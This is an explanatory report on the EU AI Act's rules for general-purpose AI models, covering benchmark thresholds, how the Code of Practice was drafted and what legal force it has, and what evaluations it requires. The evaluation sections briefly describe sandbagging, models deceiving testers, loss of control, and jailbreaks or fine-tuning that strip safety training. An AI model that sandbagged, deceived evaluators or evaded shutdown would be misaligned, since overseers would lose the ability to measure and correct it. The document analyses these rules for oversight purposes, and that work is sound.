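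Providers could run the tests themselves under fixed instructions, for example on how many runs to average and which tools to give an agent. They could not train on the test questions to raise or lower their scores. If the authority got much better results than the provider with the same method, the authority's results would count.

Hobbhahn and colleagues expect reputation to discourage providers from scoring badly on purpose, since a low score makes a model look weak to customers. That probably holds for companies competing to have the best model, but less so for a company near the cut-off, which could advertise its results on other tests.

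Honest mistakes may be as much of a problem as cheating. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, came third from last among the 33 models because it kept running out of its token allowance before answering. In the same data, Llama-2-7B, a small and much older model, appears to beat o1-preview on MATH-level-5 (73.3% to 73.0%), which is surely an error or a missing value that the method filled in. Hobbhahn and colleagues describe the exercise as a proof of concept with known failures, and write that a real version would need to be far more rigorous.

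They also checked how stable the ranking is. Leaving out any one of the four tests reversed the order of at most about 23 of the 528 pairs of models, and random errors of around five percentage points had a similar effect. That is good for a ranking, but small differences have large consequences when there is a legal cut-off. The Large model from the French company Mistral scored 0.05 below GPT-4o, and about three more correct answers on GPQA-diamond's 198 questions would have closed the gap.

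### Should failing a safety test count?

A model's general capability is an imperfect guide to how dangerous it is. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a companion study for the JRC, proposed a "dual trigger" that would consider a model's harmful tendencies as well as its capabilities. Safety benchmarks test for these tendencies directly, for example by checking whether a model answers dangerous requests.

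Because thorough safety testing is expensive, Vanschoren would divide it into two tiers:

- Tier 1 would apply to all general-purpose models. It would consist of cheap capability tests like those above, plus quick checks for manipulation and loss of control.
- Tier 2 would apply to models that pass the capability threshold or raise warning signs, and to models meant for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis. They would undergo targeted tests for particular risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

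A multidisciplinary expert group would set the minimum capability threshold and decide what counts as a warning sign. Under Article 51(3), the group could only advise, because the Commission would have to adopt any threshold with legal effect.

Vanschoren accepts that safety benchmarks are less mature than capability benchmarks and cover the relevant risks unevenly. One survey he cites counts 144 safety benchmarks, but many test only a narrow point or rely on AI-written questions, which can be unreliable.

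The proposal also fits awkwardly with the Act. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, so a weaker model that fails a safety test does not obviously belong in the class. The Commission also disregards safety measures when it classifies a model, whereas many safety benchmarks test how well those measures work. For example, AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, scores how well a model resists prompts that ask for dangerous or illegal content. A provider could improve its result by training the model to refuse such prompts, without making it less capable. If good results kept a model out of the class, providers could avoid the heaviest duties by adding the safeguards that those duties are meant to secure.

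Tier 2 would also overlap with the provider's own duty to evaluate, because a provider would have to do much of the testing that Article 55 requires to find out whether Article 55 applies to it. Safety benchmarks would be easier to use under Annex XIII, where the Commission could weigh them alongside other evidence when deciding whether to designate a particular model.

### Tests that the best models have outgrown

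A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose retiring a test once the top three models are within one percentage point of its ceiling. They also recommend reviewing the tests, thresholds and instructions every six months.

Several of their tests were close to that point when they wrote. In their data from early 2025, o3-mini already scored 97.0% on HumanEval and 95.2% on MATH-level-5. They thought HumanEval might be saturated by May 2025 and that MMLU-Pro would follow soon after. GPQA-diamond had the most room left, with a best score of 71.7%, but in November 2025 Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 91.9% on it. Models have improved a great deal since then, and as of December 2026 these four tests are of little use for distinguishing between the most advanced models.

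This means that the score stops separating the most advanced models from the rest, which is what classification requires. A model that answered every question correctly would score 4.90 on the formula, and o3-mini had already reached 3.11. As more models approach the maximum, a small, cheap model can score almost as high as the best one. Whether a model met a cut-off near the top would then depend on a few questions, while a lower cut-off would cover nearly every new model.

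Under the one-point rule, GPQA-diamond might never formally count as saturated. Some of its questions may be unanswerable or have wrong official answers, so the best models could level off below 99%. Hobbhahn and colleagues would let the regulator lower the ceiling in such cases, which would require it to make another judgment.

Replacing the tests is difficult because their selection criteria conflict. Public questions leak into training data, and tests hard enough for the best models tend to be long and expensive. The agent tests are more demanding than the other four, but a provider has more freedom in how it sets up an agent, and so more room to underperform on purpose. Another candidate is the "time horizon" used by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task that an AI agent completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would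 need. Vanschoren reports that this figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The measure has no maximum score, but somebody has to keep producing longer tasks.

Six-monthly updates would also be hard to make through delegated acts. If Parliament or the Council used the full objection period, each update would enter into force just as the next one was due. The Commission could instead write a self-adjusting formula into law, for example by tying the cut-off to the current best models. But somebody would still have to choose the new tests, and the Commission could not leave that choice to an expert group if the choice determined which companies the law covers.

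### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission has been considering a new threshold since at least the summer of 2025. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that the Commission planned to brief member states at the AI Board's meeting on 18 September that year. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies. The Commission preferred to handle this separately from its wider plans to simplify digital law, and the Omnibus did not change Article 51.

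According to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026), an internal planning document from early 2026 showed that the Commission had "tentatively scheduled" a delegated act on the compute threshold for 2026. Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026) reported that the same document gave low priority to the criteria for designating a model. LexisNexis added that it was unclear whether this meant nothing would happen that year. The official text as of 27 July 2026 still contains the old threshold.

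The case for raising the threshold is that it no longer picks out the most advanced models. Dozens of models may now exceed it, and each takes up some of the AI Office's time. A higher threshold would let the Office concentrate on the few companies at the frontier.

However, a model does not become safer when a rival releases a better one. A model that could help somebody build a biological weapon in 2025 can still do so in 2027, when it may be far behind the frontier. Raising the threshold would end its provider's duty to evaluate it unless the Commission designated the model individually, and the Commission has not yet shown that it will use that power. Companies also need to know the rules before they plan a training run, and frequent changes make that harder.

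A compute threshold would still be needed alongside benchmarks, because a developer can estimate a model's compute in advance but cannot test the model until it exists. Test results are more useful later, when a provider argues that its model is not among the most advanced. Bertuzzi reported in 2025 that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revised threshold together with a way for providers to rebut it. Article 52 already lets providers contest the classification, but they choose which results to submit. The Commission could name a common set of tests for these disputes in its guidelines, without a delegated act. Guidelines are not binding, but a provider that left out a named test would have to explain why.

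## Who wrote the Code of Practice, and what legal force does it have?

Thirteen independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, in a process that the European Commission's AI Office designed and ran. Providers can choose to follow the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, but the Commission can still conclude that a provider that follows it has broken the law.

### Where the idea came from

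The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, from 2021, had no rules on general-purpose models. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the Council and Parliament each drafted some, but neither proposed a code of practice. The Council wanted to apply the requirements for high-risk systems to general-purpose AI once the Commission had adopted an implementing act. Parliament wanted the law itself to set duties for "foundation models", a common name for these models at the time.

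The idea probably goes back to a joint paper by France, Germany and Italy in November 2023, late in the negotiations on the final law. The three governments supported "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models and opposed "un-tested norms", according to a Reuters report published by Inquirer, *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Under their proposal, developers would have to publish model cards, short documents describing a model's capabilities and limits. There would be no sanctions at first, but governments could introduce them later if developers broke the code.

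Verfassungsblog (2023) attributed the paper to pressure from two foundation model developers, Germany's Aleph Alpha and France's Mistral. Parliament and Spain, which then chaired the Council, had proposed stricter rules for the most powerful models, including adversarial testing before release and external audits afterwards.

Codes of practice entered the Act during the trilogue, the closed negotiations between Parliament, the Council and the Commission. No public record shows who proposed them, so the only evidence linking them to the joint paper is timing and similar wording. The three governments got only part of what they wanted, because the Act sets binding duties, enforced by fines, that apply whether or not a provider follows a code.

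Campaigners saw the outcome as a victory for industry. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, a 2025 investigation with the campaign group LobbyControl, argues that a 36-hour negotiating session in December 2023 severely weakened the binding duties and left important safeguards to a voluntary code. This is partly right for evaluations, because the duty to evaluate is binding but legislators left nearly all the detail to others.

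### Eleven months of drafting

The Act required a code to be ready by 2 May 2025, nine months after the Act entered into force, but set hardly any rules on how to write it. The AI Office was to "encourage and facilitate" the work. It could invite providers and national authorities to participate, while civil society, academics, independent experts and others "may support the process". Article 56 does not provide for a vote or specify who writes the text.

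| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 July 2024 | The AI Office invites people to take part and opens a consultation, which receives 427 submissions |
| 30 September 2024 | Nearly 1,000 people attend the first plenary |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft, 36 pages |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft, 66 pages |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft, with 18 commitments, 16 of them for systemic-risk models |
| 10 July 2025 | Final version, in three chapters |
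| 1 August 2025 | The Commission publishes its adequacy assessment and the first signatories |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties for general-purpose models begin to apply |

The AI Office set up four working groups. One covered transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models. The other three covered how providers of systemic-risk models should identify and assess risks, reduce them, and organise their risk management. The drafters later merged the work of these three groups into the Safety and Security chapter.

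Participants commented on each draft in writing and at meetings, which were almost all online. A fourth round of comments followed the third draft, and the final version came out more than two months late. Providers then had 23 days to study it before their duties began.

The experts who chaired the groups were unpaid. Most had a background in computer science or AI governance, and only those responsible for copyright were lawyers. A majority worked at institutions outside the EU, including Stanford, Oxford, Cambridge and universities in Montréal and Ottawa. This is not surprising, since much of the field's research happens in North America and Britain, but it was an unusual way to produce a text that helps companies comply with EU law.

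### Who could decide what

The AI Office had the most control over the process. It chose the chairs, wrote the consultation questions, set the timetable, published the drafts and gave the chairs legal advice. It also kept some subjects for itself. In the second draft, it suggested in a note that the meaning of "systemic risk" might belong in the Commission's own guidelines. It wrote the template for public summaries of training data, although Article 56 lists those summaries among the subjects for a code. Every provider must use that template, whether or not it has signed the Code.

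The chairs controlled the text. They had to consider comments but did not need consensus, so they sometimes adopted rules that most participants opposed. The Commission did not welcome all of their choices either. One of the law professors who led the work on copyright later wrote that he knew of no other non-legislative EU instrument that the institutions had asked independent experts to draft in this way.

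Providers could not veto the text, but they could refuse to sign it. "If they don't sign the Code, it's going to be a joke," a civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory. The chairs therefore had a reason to accommodate the largest companies even when they disagreed with them.

Member states played little part in the drafting, although the idea for a code had probably come from three of them. The AI Board mostly observed and advised, and no national authority was operating before the drafting ended. Parliament had no formal role under Article 56, but the drafters consulted its working group on the AI Act in every round.

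The legal scholar Martin Ebers overlooked these consultations when he complained, in Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025), that the Code was being drafted without input from Parliament or oversight by member states. His broader criticism is more convincing, because an EU regulation governs how standards bodies work, whereas the AI Office made up most of the procedure for the Code as it went along.

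No single body controlled the whole process of drafting the Code, signing it and finding it adequate, so it is hard to hold anybody responsible for a particular rule on evaluations. The signing and the adequacy finding took only three weeks, which suggests that the main parties had settled most of their differences before the text was published. IAPP reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology, described the Code as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs".

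### Did industry have too much influence?

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained mainly about a series of workshops that only model providers could attend. Fifteen US companies made up nearly half of the reported invitation list, and they could talk directly to the chairs. The other 350 or so organisations took part in crowded online meetings, where they submitted questions in advance and voted on which ones the chairs should answer. They could not unmute themselves or use a chat function. Participants said the organisers had promised them minutes of the provider workshops but did not send any.

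Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. A representative of Article 19, a human rights organisation, said the organisers told them then that only minor changes were possible. Small organisations also struggled with the short deadlines, since they often had one or two people following the entire process.

In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers. They did so in number, but not in access to the people writing the text.

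Complaints about access continued until the end of the drafting. Nemitz and Oueslati wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (June 2025) that the Commission had given a few leading US companies privileged access in the final stage. The US mission to the EU had also sent the Commission a letter objecting to the Code, according to Euronews (2025).

The co-chair who described the process defends the provider workshops by pointing out that Article 56 says providers may "participate" while others may "support the process". Providers are also the only ones who must meet the duties and can sign the Code, and they know their own technology best. Other participants could ask the chairs for separate meetings.

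This is a good legal defence, though it comes from somebody who helped run the process. Article 56 allowed the workshops, but it did not require the organisers to withhold the minutes from everyone else. It also asks for codes to take "due account of the needs and interests of all interested parties, including affected persons". Outsiders will find it hard to check how those interests were balanced, because the chairs need the AI Office's written permission to disclose details of the drafting before July 2030.

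It is also hard to show that access changed the text. The best evidence concerns the list of risks that providers must assess. The second draft treated "large-scale, illegal discrimination" as a systemic risk. In papers with identical wording, Google and Microsoft asked for it to become optional. The third draft moved it to a list of risks for "potential consideration", which meant a provider would have to examine it only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities.

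The companies got what they asked for, but the papers went to member states, so the workshops may not have mattered. The drafters also had a legal reason for the change, since discrimination is not specific to models with high-impact capabilities. But some of the Act's negotiators did not accept this reading. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reported that in March 2025 a group of members of the European Parliament wrote to Virkkunen of their "grave concern" that the drafts were watering the law down. The group included Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's work on the Act. Lead members viewed the final version more favourably, as a compromise that kept the core protections.

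The two campaign groups also objected to the consultants who supported the AI Office: Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024. Intellera belonged to Accenture, a partner of several large AI companies, and the think tank's corporate members included Google, Meta and Microsoft. Euronews (2025) reported in June that the groups were taking the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

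People who dealt with the consultants said the consultants organised meetings and summarised written comments for the drafters. Summaries can affect which arguments reach the drafters, but nobody has shown that these consultants slanted theirs. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the groups consulted, said such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest but could be a political problem.

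Other critics thought the drafters had been too strict with industry. Ebers argued on Verfassungsblog that the third draft went beyond the Act, above all by requiring external evaluators to assess systemic-risk models before release. Article 55 requires evaluation and adversarial testing but does not mention external evaluators. Meta, Google and Microsoft also argued that the drafts went beyond the Act.

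A code cannot add to a provider's legal duties, so a company that considers a rule excessive may refuse to sign and defend its own interpretation of Article 55. This limits the harm if the drafters went too far. But the drafters also could not make external evaluation compulsory for a company that refuses to sign, unless Article 55 already requires it.

### Why a code instead of a standard?

The EU normally turns broad safety requirements into technical detail through harmonised standards. Soder and Prović explain in *From Code to Compliance* (2025) that this can take years, while the duties for general-purpose models were to apply within one year. The Code was a faster substitute.

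| | Harmonised standard | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The Commission, with a formal request | The AI Office, with an open invitation |
| Who writes it | Working groups at the European standards bodies | Thirteen experts whom the AI Office chose |
| How they settle the text | By consensus | The experts decide after consulting participants |
| Main procedural rules | Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012 | Article 56, plus arrangements made by the AI Office |
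| What gives it legal effect | The Commission publishes a reference in the EU's Official Journal | The Commission finds it adequate |

A standard would not necessarily reduce industry's influence. Soder and Prović note that standards bodies usually allow only limited public input and that their participation fees can exclude smaller groups. They think the Code's approach could be more accessible and legitimate if participation is more than a formality. Standards bodies also need consensus, which may give companies more power to delay a strict rule on evaluations. The Code's drafters could overrule companies, but those companies might then refuse to sign.

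As of early December 2026, there is no sign that the Commission has requested a harmonised standard for general-purpose models. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added a duty to request standards "without undue delay", but that amendment concerns the requirements for high-risk systems and related product laws, and does not mention Article 55.

The Act treats the Code as a stopgap until there is a standard, which could take a long time without a request for one. Even then, a general standard on risk management might leave methods of evaluation as open as they are now.

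### How the Code took effect

The Code became usable once the chairs had finished it, providers had signed it, and the authorities had assessed whether it properly covered the Act's duties.

A provider signs the Code by having a senior executive send a completed form to the AI Office. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) says that signing signals the provider's "intent to adhere" to the Code. In return, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether the provider keeps its commitments. Signatories can expect more trust from the AI Office, and the Commission may take their commitments into account if it sets a fine.

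On 1 August 2025, the Commission issued an opinion that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Digital Policy Alert notes that the AI Board was to assess the Code separately and that the Commission left open the possibility of changing it later. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* confirms that both the Commission and the Board found the Code adequate.

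The Commission assessed the Code as a whole, not any company's tests. It found that a provider could meet its duties by following the Code, but it did not certify that every evaluation a signatory carries out would be good enough.

### The dispute over "approved"

For a year it was unclear whether an adequacy assessment was enough to make the Code "approved". Article 55(2) requires providers that do not adhere to an approved code to show that they comply by other means. The Act did not define "approved", and Article 56(6) originally contained two procedures that might have counted as approval.

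Under the older text on the EU AI Act website, the AI Office and the AI Board had to assess whether a code covered the duties and publish their findings. The text did not use the word "approve" for this assessment, but it separately allowed the Commission to adopt an implementing act to "approve a code of practice and give it a general validity within the Union".

Ebers therefore argued that the Code would take effect only through an implementing act. The law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge expected the Commission to adopt one, and part of the Commission's questions and answers suggested that it would. But elsewhere the Commission told providers that they could rely on the Code once the AI Office and the Board had found it adequate. It repeated this in its July 2025 guidelines and has acted on that basis since.

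The co-chair who led the copyright work came to the same conclusion. He compared the Act with the EU's data protection law, which distinguishes a supervisory authority's approval of a code from a later Commission decision to give it general validity. On this view, a positive assessment would give the Code its ordinary, limited effect, and an implementing act would give it greater effect.

It was never clear what effect general validity would have had. The co-chair thought it would make the Code the only acceptable way to comply, even for companies that had not signed it. If so, the Commission could have turned a voluntary text by independent experts into something close to binding rules on evaluation, subject to the control of a committee of member states. A milder interpretation is that general validity would only have confirmed the Code's status throughout the EU. The co-chair wrote before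 the Omnibus, so his account of this power is now only of historical interest.

### What the Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act and give it general validity. According to Recital 41 of the European Parliament and Council text, formal approval is "not strictly necessary" for codes with so little legal effect. Providers should be able to rely on a code that has passed the adequacy assessment.

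The legislators did not amend Articles 53 and 55, which still use the word "approved" although the procedure it seemed to refer to is gone. Recital 41 cites Article 54(2), which concerns the representatives that foreign providers must appoint, but this is almost certainly a mistake for Article 55(2), which covers systemic-risk models. Recitals are not binding, but courts use them to interpret a law, and "assessed as adequate" is now the only sensible meaning of "approved".

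The Omnibus also changed who assesses the Code. Previously, the AI Office and the Board did this together. Under the current text on the EU AI Act's *Article 56 Codes of Practice* page, the Commission decides and the Board only gives an opinion. Member states can still object to a future version of the Code through the Board, but the Commission could find it adequate anyway.

The Code does not grant a presumption of conformity. Article 55(2) has only ever attached that presumption to harmonised standards, and Recital 41 now says expressly that codes do not grant it. Many descriptions of the Code get this wrong. Verfassungsblog, for example, published Ebers's claim that the Code would grant the presumption once the Commission had adopted it, much as a harmonised standard does.

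In a dispute, a provider that follows the Code has strong evidence in its favour, but not the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would give it. The Commission could accept that the provider had done everything in the Code and still find its evaluation inadequate under Article 55. That would be awkward for the Commission, which has declared the Code adequate, and the provider would certainly raise this in court.

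Failing to follow the Code does not automatically break the law either. A signatory that skips a commitment could argue that it met Article 55 in another way, but it would attract the AI Office's attention and could no longer rely on the Code to show compliance on that point.

### Who has signed

On 1 August 2025 the European Commission announced 26 signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By September 2026 it listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including all seven of these as well as Anthropic and Cohere. Many of the others are small firms unlikely to have a systemic-risk model, so the chapter on evaluations does not affect them.

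Epoch AI's 2025 count of developers above the compute threshold is a better guide to how much of the frontier the Code covers. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral are in that count and on the Commission's list of signatories. Meta, ByteDance, Huawei, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed.

Meta had announced in advance that it would not sign. It had objected to the Code throughout the drafting. In a confidential paper from early 2025, obtained by Corporate Europe Observatory, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and a "significant threat to AI innovation in the EU". It also said publicly that the requirements went beyond the AI Act, and its chief lobbyist had warned that Meta would not sign without significant changes. The third draft was weaker in several places, but the changes evidently did not satisfy Meta.

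xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It must therefore find other ways to demonstrate that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright, but for evaluations the Commission treats it as a signatory. The Act does not clearly allow this. Article 56(7) lets providers without systemic-risk models sign up only to the parts on ordinary duties, but does not cover a company that chooses the safety rules alone. The Commission accepted xAI's signature anyway. By the same logic, a systemic-risk provider could sign the other two chapters and leave out the one on evaluations.

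Signatories can also influence how the Code works in practice. In February 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model developers see EU launch task force* that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others had joined a task force, led by the AI Office, that coordinates on guidance, technical developments and research.

The AI Office chairs the group, so the companies do not control it, but a provider that has refused to sign the Code cannot use the group to argue for its own interpretation.

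### What other providers must show

The Act does not define the "alternative adequate means" by which a provider that has not signed the Code must show that it complies. Meta, for instance, has to explain how it evaluates a new systemic-risk model and why its methods satisfy Article 55, and the Commission decides whether they do.

The Code serves as a reference point even for providers that reject it. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that they could compare their own measures with those in the Code and explain the gaps. It also warns that these providers may receive more requests for information, because the AI Office will know less about how they work.

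Legally, though, the Commission must judge a provider's methods against Article 55 and cannot reject them merely because they differ from the Code. If a provider used its own staff for a test that signatories give to outside evaluators, it would have to show that its testing still reflected the state of the art. If the Commission disagreed, it would have to explain why the testing fell short. Companies that refuse to sign are in a stronger position now that general validity has been removed, because the Commission can no longer try to extend the Code to them.

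### The power to impose common rules

The Omnibus left one stronger power in place. Under Article 56(9), the Commission may adopt "common rules" on the duties in Articles 53 and 55 through an implementing act, if the committee of member states agrees. These rules could cover how providers assess systemic risks, and they would bind every provider, including those that never signed the Code. Without new legislation, this is the main way the Commission itself can write binding rules on providers' evaluations.

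The Commission can set common rules in place of a code only if a code could not be finalised by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. The threat of such rules probably encouraged providers to cooperate during the drafting, since they would have had less influence over the Commission's rules. Neither condition is met now that the Code is finished and has a positive assessment.

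If evaluation methods changed and the signatories blocked an update to the Code, the Commission could arguably withdraw its positive assessment and impose common rules. The deadline in Article 56(9) seems to apply only to finishing a code, not to finding it inadequate, and the Commission must keep monitoring whether the Code achieves its objectives. It has said that the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years.

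The Commission would have good reasons to hesitate before replacing the Code with common rules. It would be rejecting a text it had endorsed, and companies that had organised their testing around the Code would lose their main means of demonstrating compliance. Implementing acts also cannot amend or supplement a law, as Ebers pointed out in Verfassungsblog, so common rules could specify how to carry out the evaluations that Article 55 requires but could not create new duties.

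A refusal to sign, even by a company as large as Meta, does not trigger the power, because the assessment is about whether the Code covers the Act's duties, not how many providers have accepted it. If several more large companies left, the Commission could argue that the Code was no longer achieving its objectives, but it would still have to show that this made the Code inadequate.

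## What must an evaluation under the Code contain, and what is left to the provider?

Signatories of the Code must test each systemic-risk model for four named dangers, try to bring out its full abilities, and usually involve outside evaluators. They choose the tests within those limits and decide how much risk is acceptable. The Code doesn't list approved tests or set a passing score.

The rules are in the Code's Safety and Security chapter. The full text is on the *Safety & Security Chapter* page of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI.

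### Where testing fits in

Every signatory writes a safety and security framework, a standing document on how it assesses and reduces systemic risks. Before it releases a model, it carries out a full assessment:

1. It identifies the systemic risks that the model could pose and describes scenarios in which each could cause harm.
2. It analyses each risk. This is the stage at which it evaluates the model. It also gathers information from elsewhere, such as research and incident records, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
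3. It compares the results with the acceptance criteria in its framework.
4. If the risks are acceptable, it may go ahead. If they are not, it must add safeguards, or restrict or hold back the model, and then assess the risks again.
5. It sends the AI Office a Model Report that explains the results and the decision.

Four risks are compulsory for every systemic-risk model:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as making it much easier for somebody to develop or use a weapon of this kind;
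- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, such as enabling large and sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure;
- harmful manipulation, the strategic distortion of what people believe or do, aimed at large populations or at high-stakes decision-makers.

The provider must also look for other systemic risks, such as risks to privacy, non-discrimination or democratic processes. It decides whether any of these stem from its model, so two providers with similar models can test for different things.

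Between full assessments, signatories run lighter tests at "trigger points" that they set themselves, such as reaching a certain amount of training compute or gaining a new group of users. These tests can be fully automated and need not meet the Code's detailed standards, which apply only to the full assessment. If the results are worrying, a signatory may have to look more closely or start a full assessment early.

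The Model Report must include all evaluation results that help to explain the model's systemic risks. It must also describe how the provider ran and scored each test, and include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. The AI Office should have the report by the day of release. But if the Office thinks a provider is acting in good faith, the provider may send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it first sends an interim version. The interim version covers the provider's reasons for going ahead but not the detailed test results, so the Office may not see those until three weeks after the public starts using the model. The provider does not need the Office's approval to release the model.

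### What kinds of test count

Measure 3.2 contains the main duty to evaluate. Signatories must conduct "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations", covering every form of input and output relevant to the risk. The evaluations must assess the model's capabilities (what it can do), propensities (what it tends to do), affordances (what its tools and surroundings allow it to do) or effects.

The Code's examples of evaluation methods include benchmarks, red-teaming, human uplift studies and "model organisms". Uplift studies compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help. Model organisms are models that researchers deliberately train to have a dangerous trait so that they can study it. The Code does not make any of these methods compulsory, but signatories can hardly treat red-teaming as optional, because Article 55 of the Act requires adversarial testing. The only type of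 test that Measure 3.2 always requires is open-ended testing, in which evaluators explore the model without a fixed script to look for unexpected behaviour.

Appendix 3 sets out how good the evaluations have to be. They must have "high scientific and technical rigour", which the Code divides into three qualities:

- Internal validity means that the result is accurate within the test. A provider can show this with large enough samples, repeated runs, and checks that the model did not see the answers during training.
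- External validity means that the result is a good guide to how the model behaves outside the test.
- Reproducibility means that others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

These are ordinary standards in experimental science, and they rule out a lot of weak testing. For example, a provider could not rely on a single run of a public test whose answers are widely available online. But the Code leaves the provider to judge how large a sample must be and how closely a test must resemble the real world.

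### Bringing out a model's full ability

A model can fail a test because it lacks an ability or because the testers did not draw that ability out. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Testers may give it more computing time for each answer, let it use tools, write better prompts or fine-tune it on similar tasks. They may also add scaffolding, which is software that lets a model plan, act and retry over many steps.

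Signatories must use elicitation methods that are at least state-of-the-art and that reduce the risk of underestimating the model's capabilities. They must also reduce the risk that the model deceives its testers, for example by sandbagging (doing badly on purpose).

The Code sets two minimum levels of effort. Testers must match the skills of the people who would misuse the model in the provider's own risk scenario, and the conditions in which customers are likely to use it. If the scenario involves a state intelligence agency, testers need to get as much out of the model as that agency could, but much less effort is enough for a scenario involving one amateur with a laptop. A provider that chooses a scenario with less skilled attackers therefore also lowers the standard for its own testing.

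Evaluations must also test the provider's safeguards, including against people who try to break them. Typical attacks are jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training, and fine-tuning that removes that training. The more a provider relies on a safeguard to call a risk acceptable, the more thoroughly it must test that safeguard. In its Model Report, the provider compares the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model, so the AI Office can see how much the safeguards reduce the risk.

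### Who does the testing

Evaluation teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk they are evaluating. The Code suggests a doctorate or equivalent experience, authorship of a recognised evaluation method, or three years of relevant work. Teams need adequate computing power, staff and engineering support, and enough access to the model. Access can include the model's internal workings and a "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse dangerous requests.

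They also need time. Companies under pressure to launch a model may squeeze testing into the last few days before release. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most risks and methods, but a provider can argue that a particular test needs less.

Signatories must test the model themselves and also have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test it for each systemic risk. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and good information security. They get the same kind of access and time as internal teams, and signatories may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of the evaluators' tests without their permission.

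An evaluator counts as independent only if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider. The Code refers to providers "procuring" evaluators, so a fee alone does not seem to disqualify one. It is less clear whether a small firm that earns most of its income from one AI company would qualify. The AI Office has held a workshop on the subject and published a report of it, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The provider chooses its evaluator but must explain the choice in its Model Report.

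AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* defends the rule on outside evaluators as a response to longstanding concerns about AI companies. It also welcomes the duty to publish summaries, because several companies had released no safety framework at all and many of the documents companies publish about their models left out safety testing. The summaries are a limited safeguard, because signatories have to publish them only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove commercially sensitive information.

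After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent outside researchers free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The provider may not retaliate against researchers who follow certain rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These researchers can find problems that the first evaluators missed, but only after the model is on the market.

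### When a provider can do without outside evaluators

A provider does not need external evaluators if it cannot find qualified ones "despite using early search efforts", such as a public call open for 20 business days. It must justify this to the AI Office and account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Since the provider judges who is qualified, it could read the criteria so strictly that nobody qualifies. There may also be a real shortage, because few organisations can both test advanced models and design, say, a good experiment on political persuasion.

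The other exception is for a "similarly safe or safer model". The provider compares the new model with a reference model and has to meet three conditions for the risk in question:

- It does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause harm.
- On short, state-of-the-art benchmarks of general and risk-specific abilities, the new model's scores are "all lower than or equal to" those of the reference model.
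- It knows of no other difference between the two that could materially increase the risk.

The reference model must itself count as safe. It can qualify if it was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, or if it has been through a full assessment and the AI Office has its Model Report. In both cases, the provider must also know the model well and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. A model released in early 2025 can therefore serve as a reference even if nobody has evaluated it under the Code.

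This exception makes sense for smaller and cheaper versions of an existing model, because repeating every external test on them would produce little new information. A company's new flagship should not normally qualify, because it is meant to outperform the last one. But the provider may disregard "minor increases" in capability if they do not materially increase the risk. Once a new model has completed its assessment, it can become the reference for the next, so a series of minor increases could add up to a large one without an outside evaluator testing for that risk.

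Under the exception, the provider still has to carry out its own evaluations, but it does not have to arrange external testing before release or give outside researchers access afterwards. If the exception applies to all the model's risks, the provider also does not have to update the Model Report every six months. If a reference model turns out not to be safe, the provider has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

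### An example: testing for harmful manipulation

Suppose that a company wants to release a new chatbot model in the EU. The company and all the numbers below are invented.

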